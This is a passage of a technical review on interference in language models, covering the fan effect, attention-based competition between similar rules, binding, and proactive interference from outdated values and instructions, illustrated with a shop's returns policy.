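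Real policies mix similar rules with unrelated ones. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, extend the formula to such mixtures and show that the first few similar items cause most of the drop in the right item's weight. In their example, the right document scores 9, a similar one 8 and an unrelated one 1. Among 100 unrelated documents, the right one gets a weight of 0.97. Replacing ten of those with similar ones cuts the weight to 0.21, and replacing the other 90 as well cuts it to 0.03. A shop that deleted half of its near-duplicates might therefore see little improvement.

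In practice, scores vary from one request to the next, so a competitor can sometimes outscore the right rule. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates this failure from one in which no competitor outscores the right rule, but many score almost as high and together take most of the attention weight. The first failure seems more likely to produce a substitution, while the second might produce a recombination or leave too little of any rule for the model to use.

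### The same logarithm as in ACT-R

When the competitors match the query exactly as well as the right rule does, g is zero and the weight is 1 / (1 + n). The fan is n + 1, because it counts the right rule along with its competitors. Taking logarithms gives

ln w = −ln(fan)

This has the same form as the S − ln fan term in ACT-R, apart from the constant S. When g is above zero, the formula becomes

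ln w = −ln(1 + n × e^(−g))

so a partly similar competitor counts as a fraction of a rule. Five competitors with a gap of 1 add 5 × e^(−1), or about 1.8, to the fan. By this measure, "opened" has a fan somewhere between one and two, because "unopened" is similar but not identical. That fits the Dutch experiment in which words of similar meaning slowed people down even though no word was repeated.

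The shared logarithm is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people and transformers retrieve information in the same way. Any system that divides a fixed amount equally among n competing items gives each one 1/n of it. ACT-R also adds a separate term for each cue, whereas an attention head combines everything into one query. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, also compare ACT-R with attention, but they use ACT-R to decide what to measure in a model and don't fit its equations to the results.

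### Patterns stored too close together

Work on Hopfield networks leads to a similar conclusion. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores patterns and, given a partial or noisy version of one, returns the closest match. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that one update of a modern version of this network is the same calculation as transformer attention.

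They define a pattern's separation as its match with itself minus its best match with any other stored pattern:

Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − max(xᵢ·xⱼ), taken over every other pattern j

The proven upper bound on the retrieval error grows in proportion to the number of other patterns but shrinks exponentially as the target pattern's separation from them grows. The network retrieves a well-separated pattern almost perfectly in one update.

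Suppose each rule in the returns policy is a pattern of length 1. The rule for opened items has a similarity of 0.9 to the rule for unopened items and 0.2 to the gift-wrapping rule, so its separation from them is 0.1 and 0.8. The network multiplies each separation by a constant that sets how sharply it discriminates. If that constant is 10 and the query exactly matches the stored rule for opened items, the gaps are 1 and 8. The rule for opened items then gets a weight of 0.73 when its only competitor is the rule for unopened items, and more than 0.999 when its only competitor is the gift-wrapping rule.

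When a few patterns resemble each other and differ from all the rest, the network can settle on a blend of them, even if it starts from one of the group. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a metastable state. It suggests how a language model might recombine two rules, since an attention head that gives weight to both lines passes on some information from each. But the blend is a list of numbers inside the network, and the model still has to write one token at a time. If it mixes a 30-day limit with a 60-day limit, it is more likely to write "30" or "60" than "45".

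### Keeping each remedy with its condition

A model can find both returns rules and still match "opened" with the wrong remedy. To avoid this, it has to keep track of which pieces of information belong together. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave the model short texts saying, for example, that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lived in.

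They altered the numbers inside the model while it processed the text, and found that it adds the same kind of tag to a name and to the country that goes with it, and later selects the country whose tag matches the name's. When they swapped the tags on the two countries, the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Its accuracy, judged against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random numbers of the same size had almost no effect.

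This is good evidence that the tags cause the answers, and it shows that recombination can happen without any loss of content. Both countries were still in the text and the model still used them, but it matched them to the wrong people. As the researchers moved two tags closer together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing between two people would give.

According to Feng and Steinhardt, a tag doesn't depend on the words it marks, so two rules with very similar wording could still have clearly different tags. If models relied on tags alone, they might be no more likely to mix parts of two near-duplicate rules than parts of any other two rules.

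Later work suggests that language models use more than one method to find information in a list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples, such as "Ann loves pie". The models found answers partly by a group's position in the list, partly by the words in the question, and partly through a direct pointer to the answer. Position worked well at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it often pointed to neighbouring groups, and the other two methods made up for this. A simulation that combined all three methods scored 0.95 for similarity to one model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, while position alone scored 0.44.

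Similar wording could plausibly cause errors when a model retrieves information using the words in the question, although the experiments used distinct names and foods and didn't test this. The blurred position could instead explain some errors. The two returns rules are next to each other, as near-duplicates often are, so a model might confuse them because they are close together. An experiment has to vary distance and similarity separately to tell which causes the errors.

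### Interference within a sentence

The most direct comparisons between attention and human interference come from studies of grammar. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the verb should be "was", because its subject is "key". People read the wrong verb faster in this sentence than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty". A common explanation is that "were" makes readers search their memory for a plural subject, and they sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake because it is plural, so they don't notice the error.

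Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When a noun other than the subject matched an incorrect verb in number, GPT-2 gave that verb a higher probability. The noun also drew attention away from the subject in attention heads that specialize in linking verbs to subjects.

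GPT-2 is an odd model of human memory, however, because even its smallest version has 144 heads and so performs 144 lookups at every token, while theories of human reading allow for one or two per word. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore built a small model with a single head. It showed interference from both grammar and meaning. In "The drawer with the knife cuts", the word "knife" drew attention away from "drawer", because knives cut things. When a distractor matched in both number and meaning, the two effects added up, as they do in people.

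One of the GPT-2 attention heads that Timkey and Linzen examined showed only the grammatical effect, and another showed only the effect of meaning. Two rules might therefore compete closely in one head and much less in another, so no single measure of the gap between them would describe the whole model.

The resemblance to people has limits. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers on two kinds of sentence. In sentences like the one about the key, a plural distractor made the wrong verb about five times as probable on average, in line with human reading. In sentences such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", the models disagreed with each other and none reproduced the full human pattern. The researchers also note that the models may have learned these mistakes from text written by people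 who make them. In that case, a human-like error would be weak evidence of how the model retrieves anything.

### What a single lookup leaves out

A transformer stacks its heads in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A later layer can correct a poor lookup or make it worse, so a weight of 0.73 doesn't mean the model will be right 73% of the time. In Timkey and Linzen's single-head model, the subject received only 53–56% of the attention given to the two nouns even when the distractor didn't match the verb, while people judged the same sentences correctly 75–90% of the time.

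Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well attention predicts failure. Five small open models had to find a fact in a text, and Liu recorded how much attention the most relevant heads gave to it in 126,473 trials. The logarithm of that attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2–8%. In one model, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, roughly half of what the fact received in a short text, and then rose steeply.

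This supports the formula's emphasis on competition, but with a threshold, adding one similar rule might have no visible effect and adding the next might cause many errors. Liu measured attention without altering it, so the results show that attention predicts failure, not that it causes it.

The one-step picture also omits the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. A model might write "the headphones are opened, so the limit is 30 days" and then use that sentence, which is closer to the answer and names the customer's case. Bansal and colleagues prove that, in a single attention layer, a reasoning token's attention to the target limits how much information it can carry from the target. If none of the reasoning picks up the right rule, more reasoning won't help. This limit matters most when the right rule gets almost no weight. With one close competitor, the right rule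 still gets at least half the weight in the simplified formula, so the reasoning can draw on it. But the reasoning could also repeat the wrong rule and make the error more stable.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In most of the human experiments, participants learned the material and then could no longer see it. A model's instructions stay in the context window, so it can search them again at every token and copy a line word for word instead of relying on memory. It is more like a shop assistant with the policy open on the counter, and few psychologists would expect much interference in that case. If a model still confuses two rules, it has failed to find or use them correctly, since the text is still there.

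The formula for the weight on a rule doesn't directly cover rules that a model learned in training, because their text is no longer in the model's context. These rules may be a better match for the human experiments, but they are harder to study, because an experimenter can't simply delete one and run the test again.

Response time, the main measure in fan experiments, has no direct counterpart either. A transformer does about the same amount of work for each token whether the lookup is easy or hard. The length of a model's reasoning is an imperfect substitute because it also depends on style and training. Researchers therefore measure accuracy or the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani use the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes, I saw this" to the probability of "no". If "yes" has a probability of 90%, the score is 2.2, and at 60%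 it is 0.4. The model answers "yes" in both cases, so accuracy would not reflect the change.

The direction of interference may also differ between models and people. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports that in 39 models, earlier values interfered with later ones more than the reverse, unlike typical findings in people. The human experiments are therefore a better guide to whether similar rules will interfere than to which rule a model will follow.

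### Six predictions

Some of these predictions follow from both the human findings and the attention formula, and others rest on only one of them.

1. Errors rise with similarity when the number of rules stays the same. This follows from McGeoch and McDonald's word lists and from the effect of a smaller gap. The main evidence against it would be a model that makes just as many errors when unrelated rules of equal length replace the similar ones. The task has to be hard enough to produce some errors, because a perfect score in both conditions could simply mean that the model is still above its threshold.

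2. Errors go to the most similar rule. If one competitor scores 1 below the right rule and another scores 3 below, their weights are 0.26 and 0.04, so the closer one should account for most of the substitutions. The prediction fails if wrong answers spread evenly over the other rules, or if they come from the neighbouring rule or the first one in the list regardless of wording.

3. Errors rise with fan. A model should do worse when five rules begin with "opened items" than when one does, even if both policies contain 50 rules in total. With a gap of 1, the first competitor lowers the weight by 0.27 and the fifth by only 0.05, so the effect on attention should be steepest at the start, although a threshold could delay the errors. If accuracy and answer probabilities stay flat as the fan grows, the prediction is wrong. If they fall only when the total number of rules also grows, the likelier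 cause is instruction load.

4. Recombination outpaces forgetting. As more rules share their parts, a model should become quicker to accept or produce false combinations than to lose track of the real rules. The real rules are still in view, and the binding experiments show that pieces can change partners without disappearing. King and Anderson's participants had the same weakness, since a shared subject hurt their judgment of false pairs but not of true ones. A finding that omissions and failures to recognize real rules rise just as fast would count against this prediction.

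5. A distinctive cue restores accuracy. In the experiment with outdoor and indoor games, telling people about the change of category helped even at the moment of recall. For a model, the cue could be a clearer label on the rule or a clearer description of the case in the request. If it widens the gap from 1 to 3 with five competitors present, the weight on the right rule rises from 0.35 to 0.80. The prediction fails if the cue makes no difference, or if an equally long label that doesn't distinguish the rules works just as well. In the second case, the benefit would come from added emphasis.

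6. Integrating related rules into one structure helps. The shop could replace its two lines with a single instruction to check whether the item is opened and then choose between the two remedies. This is the least secure of the six. Radvansky's experiments support it, but the later test by Anderson, Reder and their colleagues went the other way, and the attention formula gives no reason to expect a benefit unless the new wording widens the gap. Bringing the rules together could even make it easier to confuse their positions. The prediction fails if a model makes as many errors with the combined instruction as with separate lines that have the same content and length.

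## Do language models show the fan effect?

Some language models show the fan effect, though mostly in one form. When a person or place appears in many facts, they become worse at rejecting a sentence that joins the person from one fact with the place from another. They rarely fail to recognize the facts themselves.

### A first test on small models

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) ran the first test in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. Their prompt listed 26 sentences in the pattern Anderson had used with people and ended with an unfinished line such as "According to the list, in the Park, the Doctor is". They recorded the model's probabilities for "present" and "absent" as the next word and used these in place of Anderson's response times.

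The experiment used two small open models, Mistral and SOLAR, with 50 slightly altered copies of each to make sure that a result wasn't specific to one version. When the pair was missing from the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability if the person appeared in more sentences. Mistral showed a weaker effect of the same kind for places, while SOLAR gave "absent" a higher probability if the place appeared in more sentences. When the pair was in the list, fan had no significant effect on either model.

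Roberts and colleagues suspect that fan matters only when the model is uncertain. They compare its task to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is sure it is there, but someone who doesn't may have overlooked it, which is easier to do with a common card than a strange one. On this account, a sentence in the prompt shows no fan effect because the model can find it and so isn't uncertain.

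The researchers also looked for a fan effect that comes from training. They gave six models lists containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was in the list. No bird appeared twice, so fan within the prompt was constant. But people rate some birds, such as robins, as more typical than others, such as penguins. Typical birds share features with many other birds, so the researchers treated typicality as a kind of fan that models pick up in training. Mistral and SOLAR were less sure that a bird was not in the list when the bird was typical. Llama-3 showed a slight effect, and Llama-2, GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed no significant effect.

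This second result is hard to interpret. Most lists of birds contain robins, so a model might be less likely to call a robin absent for that reason alone. The experiment with people and places is closer to Anderson's, but it also has weaknesses. Some of its questions were about a person or place that wasn't in the list, and a model can reject those just because a word is missing. The researchers also excluded answers with low probabilities, using cut-offs they chose from the results. They acknowledge that the effect may be small and may not cause any mistakes.

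### Mistakes in GPT-4.1

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani did find mistakes, mainly testing GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They gave it lists of 32 facts about who was where. The first list named 32 people and 32 places once each, and the second named 16 people and 16 places twice each, which doubled the fan without adding any facts. The model then judged 64 pairs, half of them real and half recombined. Its accuracy fell from 0.991 on the first list to 0.915 on the second, or from about one mistake every two tests to about five per test.

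A longer experiment raised the maximum fan to 20. Each list contained 980 pairs of invented objects and places, with fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20 mixed in random order. Because words with different fans were in the same list, the total number of facts can't explain a difference between them. The five lists gave 9,800 questions in all.

The researchers scored each answer by the log-odds of "old" (the pair was in the list) against "new" (it wasn't), and counted any score above zero as accepting the pair. They compared the results with two older experiments on people, by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross and by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett:

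| Experiment | Range of fan | Real pairs accepted | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 0.970 to 0.988 | 0.169 to 0.525 |
| People (Reder and Ross) | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 0.09 to 0.22 |
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett) | 1 to 2 | 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

At a fan of 20, GPT-4.1 still recognized nearly every real pair but accepted more than half of the false ones. This fits the prediction that errors from recombining pairs would grow faster than errors from forgetting them. People also accepted more false pairs as the fan increased, but in Wickelgren and Corbett's experiment they failed to recognize some of the real ones too.

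The average score for false pairs rose from about −4.7, which corresponds to a 1% probability of "old", to about zero. But the average for real pairs rose too, from 6.6 to 8.3, so the gap between them shrank only from 11.3 to 8.3. Part of the change is that the model became more likely to accept anything made of frequent words. A common measure of how well someone tells real and false pairs apart is d′, which converts each acceptance rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 2.8 at a fan of 1 and 2.2 at a fan of 20, though Cao and colleagues report that it didn't fall at every step in between. Judging by the spread of the scores, raising the cut-off from 0 to, say, 5 would have rejected many of the false pairs but few of the real ones.

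The figure for a fan of 20 is harder to compare with those for other levels, because its false pairs must have included words from other parts of the list. That level had 20 objects and 20 places, so pairing each object with 20 places uses up all 400 possible combinations. However, false acceptances began to rise at a fan of 3, where plenty of unused combinations remained.

Performance hardly changed between fans of 1 and 2. The attention formula suggested that the first competitor would hurt performance the most, unless a threshold delayed the errors, so this result is evidence for a threshold or against the formula. It also contrasts with the shorter experiment, where accuracy fell noticeably between the same two levels. The long experiment had only 100 false pairs with a fan of 1, so it could have missed a small difference. It was also much harder, and the model accepted 17% of false pairs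 even when each word belonged to a single fact.

### Why false pairs seem familiar

In ACT-R, a larger fan weakens the link between a cue and each of its facts, so scores for real pairs should have fallen. Cao and colleagues think that another family of theories, called global matching, fits the results better. In these theories, a person compares a pair with everything in memory at once and adds up the matches. The pair seems more familiar the more often its words have appeared, whether or not the words appeared together.

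Suppose that a fact adds 1 to the total if it matches both words and 0.1 if it matches only one. These values are illustrative. A real pair with a fan of n has one full match and 2(n − 1) partial ones, while a false pair has 2n partial ones:

| Fan | Real pair | False pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

A model that accepts every pair above 0.5 would never reject a real one, and would start accepting false ones at a fan of 3. The example reproduces the flat start and the rise in both scores, but its gap between real and false pairs stays at 0.8, while the gap in GPT-4.1 narrowed. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both theories to the individual answers, which would be a better test than comparing the averages.

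Attention could plausibly produce something similar. If a pair is real, one sentence contains both words and should score higher than sentences that contain only one. If the pair is false, all the attention weight goes to partial matches, and the text contains no explicit statement that the pair is wrong. Having the whole list in view may therefore help a model confirm a real pair more than rule out a false one.

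GPT-4.1 was much better at rejecting new words than new pairs. Cao and colleagues also gave it lists of words related to a missing word, which often makes people remember the missing word. People accept it about as often as words they really studied, according to *Can an LLM dream?* (2026). GPT-4.1 accepted it 11.4% of the time, and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, never did. A related meaning therefore did not often confuse these models. A model has no exact match to find for a word that isn't in the text, but it has several for every word in a recombined pair.

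### Longer lists and repeated facts

Lengthening the list from 32 to 40 pairs also reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy, with some fluctuation, even when no person or place appeared twice. Replacing the people and places with nonsense strings reduced accuracy only from 0.994 to 0.968, so the invented names probably weren't the main difficulty in the long experiment.

Answering more questions also made the model accept more false pairs. In each run of the long experiment, it answered 1,960 questions in one continuous context. Its acceptance of false pairs rose from 0.127 in the first 280 questions to 0.649 in the last 280, while its acceptance of real pairs rose slightly, from 0.955 to 0.990. It was about equally likely to accept a false pair after answering "new" as after answering "old", so it wasn't just repeating its last answer. Fan and position in the test were unrelated, so this drift doesn't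 explain the fan effect, but it has the same form.

The drift may be partly a fan effect. Half of the questions named a false pair, so each word appeared with more and more partners as the test went on. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of a longer context. Researchers could separate the two by filling the same space with unrelated text, or by starting a new context for every question.

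Repetition did less harm. When Cao and colleagues presented one fact two or five times, accuracy on the others didn't drop substantially. The same is usually true when people recognize words from a list. A shop might therefore be able to repeat an important rule without weakening the rest of its policy. But the test wasn't very sensitive to harm to facts that overlap with the repeated one, which is the harm that matters most here. In the list with a fan of 2, the repeated fact shared its person with one other fact and its place with another. If repetition had hurt only those two, the average over all 31 other facts would barely have changed.

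### From facts to rules

If rules behave like these facts, a model could recognize every line of the shop's returns policy and still accept a statement that mixes two of them. This is an inference, because GPT-4.1 had to recognize facts, not act on rules. Cao and colleagues also report that models were nearly perfect when they had to recall material rather than recognize it, and finding the remedy for an opened item is arguably closer to recall.

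The inference is strongest when a model's job is to check something against a policy. Suppose the shop uses a second model to review replies, and it must decide whether the policy offers a "full refund within 30 days" on opened items. A text search would find no such rule, but a model might accept it because all of its parts appear in the policy. The risk should grow with the number of rules that mention opened items, refunds or 30 days. With only two rules the fan is small, so the shop's risk is probably low, but a manual of several hundred pages could easily use the same words in 20 rules. A test of the reviewing model has to include false combinations. Real rules alone wouldn't reveal the weakness, since GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all of the real pairs at every fan.

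In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used material slightly closer to instructions. They gave open models eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by some random text, then asked for the action that went with one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, they used a simple classifier to look for the right action in its internal numbers. Across 14 models, the classifier found it in about 32% of the failures on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Pushing the internal numbers towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in the eight models they tried this on.

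At least some wrong answers therefore occur while the right pairing is still available inside the model, although in most failures the classifier couldn't find it. This suggests that a model can give the wrong action without having lost the right one, as GPT-4.1 did with facts when it accepted both false and real pairs. The experiment didn't test the fan effect, because each noun had only one action.

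A larger fan may also matter less if another part of the question identifies the right item. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* reports a test in which models had to find one record among 300. When the other records described people with the same surname as the target, Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 98.3% correctly. The researchers suggest that the first name was enough to tell the records apart. Accuracy was lower when the other records had different names but the same format as the target, at 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1, though only Claude's decline was statistically significant.

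When a manual is very long, a separate search program may choose which passages the model sees, and a large fan could cause errors in that search first. *The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared 112 people with several such programs. As fan rose from 1 to 4, people's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 71.8%, and that of DPR, a widely used program, fell from 94.1% to 58.2%. But the programs had to find one particular sentence given only a person's name, which fits all of that person's sentences equally well. Their accuracy may therefore have fallen more because the question was ambiguous than because they confused the facts.

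### Newer models

GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the open models that Cao and colleagues used for comparison are older still. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B followed the same general pattern with lower accuracy, but the researchers ran each condition only once. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the long experiment on a leading 2026 model. *Can an LLM dream?* includes a fan test of an agent that keeps its memories as text. The agent answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly, and the paper acknowledges that these scores are too close to the maximum for a larger fan to make a visible difference.

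Related tests suggest that newer models are much better at keeping similar items apart. *Slot Machines* (2026) used sentences that require a model to attach information about two people to a single token. Large open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B regularly answered incorrectly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were correct most consistently. Within each model family, more capable models always did better.

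The improvement is also large on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one of several near-identical items in a long conversation. In an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model has to find the second poem about tapirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with eight similar items and between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. With half as much text, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

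These scores make it unlikely that a model like GPT-6 Astra would fail to retrieve one of the shop's two rules. They are less informative about recombination, because the items requested in MRCR are always in the text. GPT-4.1 was also nearly perfect on pairs that were in its list, but failed on pairs that weren't.

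## Do outdated values and instructions displace current ones?

In the fan experiments, all the facts on the list were true at the same time. But a shop's policy changes, and the old version may stay in the context window after the new one arrives. Suppose the owner writes halfway through a long conversation that store credit on opened items now lasts 45 days. The model can still see the earlier line giving 30 days, which has the same cue, and it can tell which to follow only from their order. This is the AB-AC design again, and researchers have tested versions of it on language models, first with plain values and more recently with instructions.

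### A stream of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test named PI-LLM, after proactive interference. A model reads a stream of updates to several keys, which are categories such as "tools", and then has to give the latest value of each. Their small example has three keys:

| Key | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual art | Braque | Pollock | Basquiat | seascape |
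| Tools | hook remover | plunger | ruler | hammer |
| Landform | moraine | plain | valley | dune |

The updates arrive in mixed order, so one about tools may come between two about art. The prompt names the keys before and after the updates. The right answers are "seascape", "hammer" and "dune". A model that answers "Pollock" for visual art has made a substitution.

The main experiment used 46 keys and between 3 and 400 updates for each. The larger models started with perfect scores, but accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, dropping about as many points from 4 updates to 40 as from 40 to 400. At 400 updates the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero.

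The attention formula gives a curve of much the same shape. If each outdated value's attention score is 4 below that of the latest value, the weight on the latest value is 0.85 with 10 outdated values, 0.52 with 50, 0.35 with 100 and 0.12 with 400. The weight follows an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle, when plotted against the logarithm of the number of outdated values. The match is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the gap of 4 is a free choice and many other processes would produce a similar decline.

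When there were few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from earlier in the stream, and at the highest numbers of updates, they were increasingly values that had never appeared.

### What the fixed-length control rules out

More updates also make the text longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream's length, at 46 keys with either 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost perfect when it had to report two keys and scored below 5% when it had to report all 46.

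Length and the number of outdated values were the same in both cases, so neither can explain that difference. The cases differed in how much the model had to keep track of and report, which is closer to instruction load than to similarity. A stricter control would keep the length and the questions fixed and replace the outdated values with unrelated text, as in the test with the gift-wrapping line. None of Wang and Sun's experiments does this, so the evidence for interference is mainly the content of the wrong answers.

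### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun also inserted an instruction late in the stream to forget all earlier updates to a key. With 100 updates, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Errors clustered around the values just before the instruction, perhaps because naming the key again drew attention to that part of the stream.

In another variant, models first had to estimate which part of the text mattered. They correctly chose the end, but were no more accurate afterwards. This resembles goal neglect, in which people can explain a rule but still don't follow it.

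Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. Partway through the updates, the researchers added a question about the current values and an invented answer from the assistant, then a new request followed by the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But Wang and Sun point out that the break reduces the influence of everything before it. In the shop's case, that would include all the rules that hadn't changed.

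Agents that store facts between conversations have a similar problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether such agents act on facts that someone has since revoked, and reports unsafe actions in 43.1% of cases. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered this only to 37.2%. The model had little chance of complying because nothing in its input marked which facts were superseded. Filtering those facts out before they reached the model left no unsafe actions in 1,620 cases.

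### First value or latest value?

Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models the same kind of stream but asked some questions about the first value of a key and others about the latest. Each of 46 keys received an initial value and then between 3 and 300 updates. The averages, as percentages of right answers, were:

| Updates per key | Standard models: first value | Standard models: latest value | Reasoning models: first value | Reasoning models: latest value |
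|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 92.9 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 59.1 |
| 50 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 99.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 69.1 | 10.9 | 94.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 9.9 | 82.0 | 0 |
| 300 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 73.4 | 0 |

With three updates, models retrieved the first and latest values about equally well. With more updates, the latest value became much harder to retrieve than the first, and every model scored lower overall on latest values. In the terms of the memory experiments, proactive interference was stronger than retroactive interference.

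When models failed to give the latest value, they gave an earlier value of the same key 56.1% of the time and a value from another key 0.7% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they gave no value. This fits the prediction that models which make an error give the most similar competing value. However, the values themselves indicate which key they belong to, so a model that can't identify the latest value of "tools" still has no reason to answer "Pollock". In the returns policy, store credit and a full refund are plausible remedies for any item, so a model could more easily take its answer from the wrong rule.

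Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's results into a score that reaches about 188 if the model is always right. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, had the highest score for first values, 186.4, but ranked 35th for latest values, with 22. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on both, with 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values. After 300 updates, it still gave the right latest value 71.7% of the time.

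The results for reasoning models look odd. In the latest-value test, o1 got every answer right with 3 updates and none right with 10, although random guessing among the ten values would be right about 10% of the time. All six reasoning models scored exactly zero with 50 or more updates. These scores suggest a systematic cause, such as a quirk in the prompt or the scoring, more than a gradual build-up of interference. The paper also gives two different figures, 86% and 100%, for o1's accuracy on first values after 300 updates. Wang and Sun also found that reasoning rarely helped, but they compared four reasoning models with their standard versions and found no reversal as extreme as o1's.

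The prompt's layout may also contribute to the advantage of first values. The prompt presents them in a separate block, described as initial facts, and then introduces the updates, without labelling the last update to each key. If the fifth prediction is right and a distinctive cue helps a model find the right item, this layout gave the first values an advantage unrelated to coming first. Labelling the final round of updates as well would test this.

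Earlier items don't always take precedence in other settings. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of instruction following in programming, found that models followed the first instruction best when they received all the instructions together, but the last one best when instructions arrived one at a time during editing.

### Does a larger model help?

The two studies differ on the effect of model size. Wang and Sun found that among 30 open models, larger ones resisted outdated values significantly better, while context window length made no difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in scores for first values but only 6% for latest values, a relationship that was not statistically significant.

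Much of the disagreement may come from which models each study included. Wang and Sun left out reasoning models and closed models whose size they didn't know. Chattaraj and Raj included both and had to estimate the sizes of the closed ones. They listed GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all at 2.5 trillion parameters, although the names suggest very different sizes. GPT-5 scored 99.2 for latest values and GPT-5 nano scored 21.0, so treating them as the same size could easily hide a real effect of size. The six reasoning models, most of which they listed as very large, also lowered the average for large models.

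The sizes of Meta's Llama models are public. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, their scores for latest values rise from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then fall to 57.2 at 405 billion. Size seems to help among the smaller models, which is closer to Wang and Sun's conclusion, but a very large model isn't necessarily better than a medium-sized one.

### Is this the reverse of human memory?

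Chattaraj and Raj describe their result as the opposite of the pattern in human memory, in which new material usually disrupts old material more than the reverse. They did not test people, and they acknowledge that the balance in humans depends on the conditions. One of the works they cite for the human pattern is Underwood's 1957 comparison of published experiments, but its main result was about proactive interference, in which old material disrupts new material.

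Wang and Sun instead say that people's recall of the latest value levels off as outdated values accumulate, while models' recall keeps getting worse. They too rely on earlier human studies, in which people had to remember the material, whereas a model still has the whole stream in its context.

### When an instruction replaces another

Unlike a value, which a model only has to report, an instruction has to change what the model does. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which a user sets requirements for the answers, such as avoiding pronouns. In one version, the user replaces the requirement every five or ten turns. The study tested 11 models and used another model to judge whether each answer met the current requirement.

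Each time the user replaced the requirement, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then often declined faster than it had at the start. The recovery resembles the release from proactive interference that Wickens found in people, but a simpler explanation is that the user had just stated the new requirement. Accuracy also fell by 26% on average over conversations in which the requirement never changed, so models drift from instructions even when there is no outdated one.

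The faster decline could come from interference or just from the longer conversation. Restating the same requirement at turn 11, instead of replacing it, would help separate the two. The researchers drew their requirements at random from a pool of 1,446, so an old requirement and its replacement would rarely be near-duplicates. Because the judge checked only the current requirement, an answer that also obeyed the old one would still pass.

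Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, uses the term "residue" for that second kind of error, in which a model still follows an instruction that has lapsed. Residue is hard to detect when the old and new versions are similar. If a user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word answer satisfies both, and Yang's scoring excludes such cases. Likewise, a customer who writes to the shop on day 20 gets store credit under both the old limit and the new one, and only requests between day 31 and day 45 show which limit the model applied.

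Yang trained three Qwen3 models to write down which instructions were in force before answering. Their average scores on five benchmarks rose by 6.4 to 12.7 points. The largest model gained 14.7 points on multi-turn conversations, but it also gained 8.6 on single requests, where there is usually nothing outdated to track. Better tracking of changes can therefore explain only part of the improvement.

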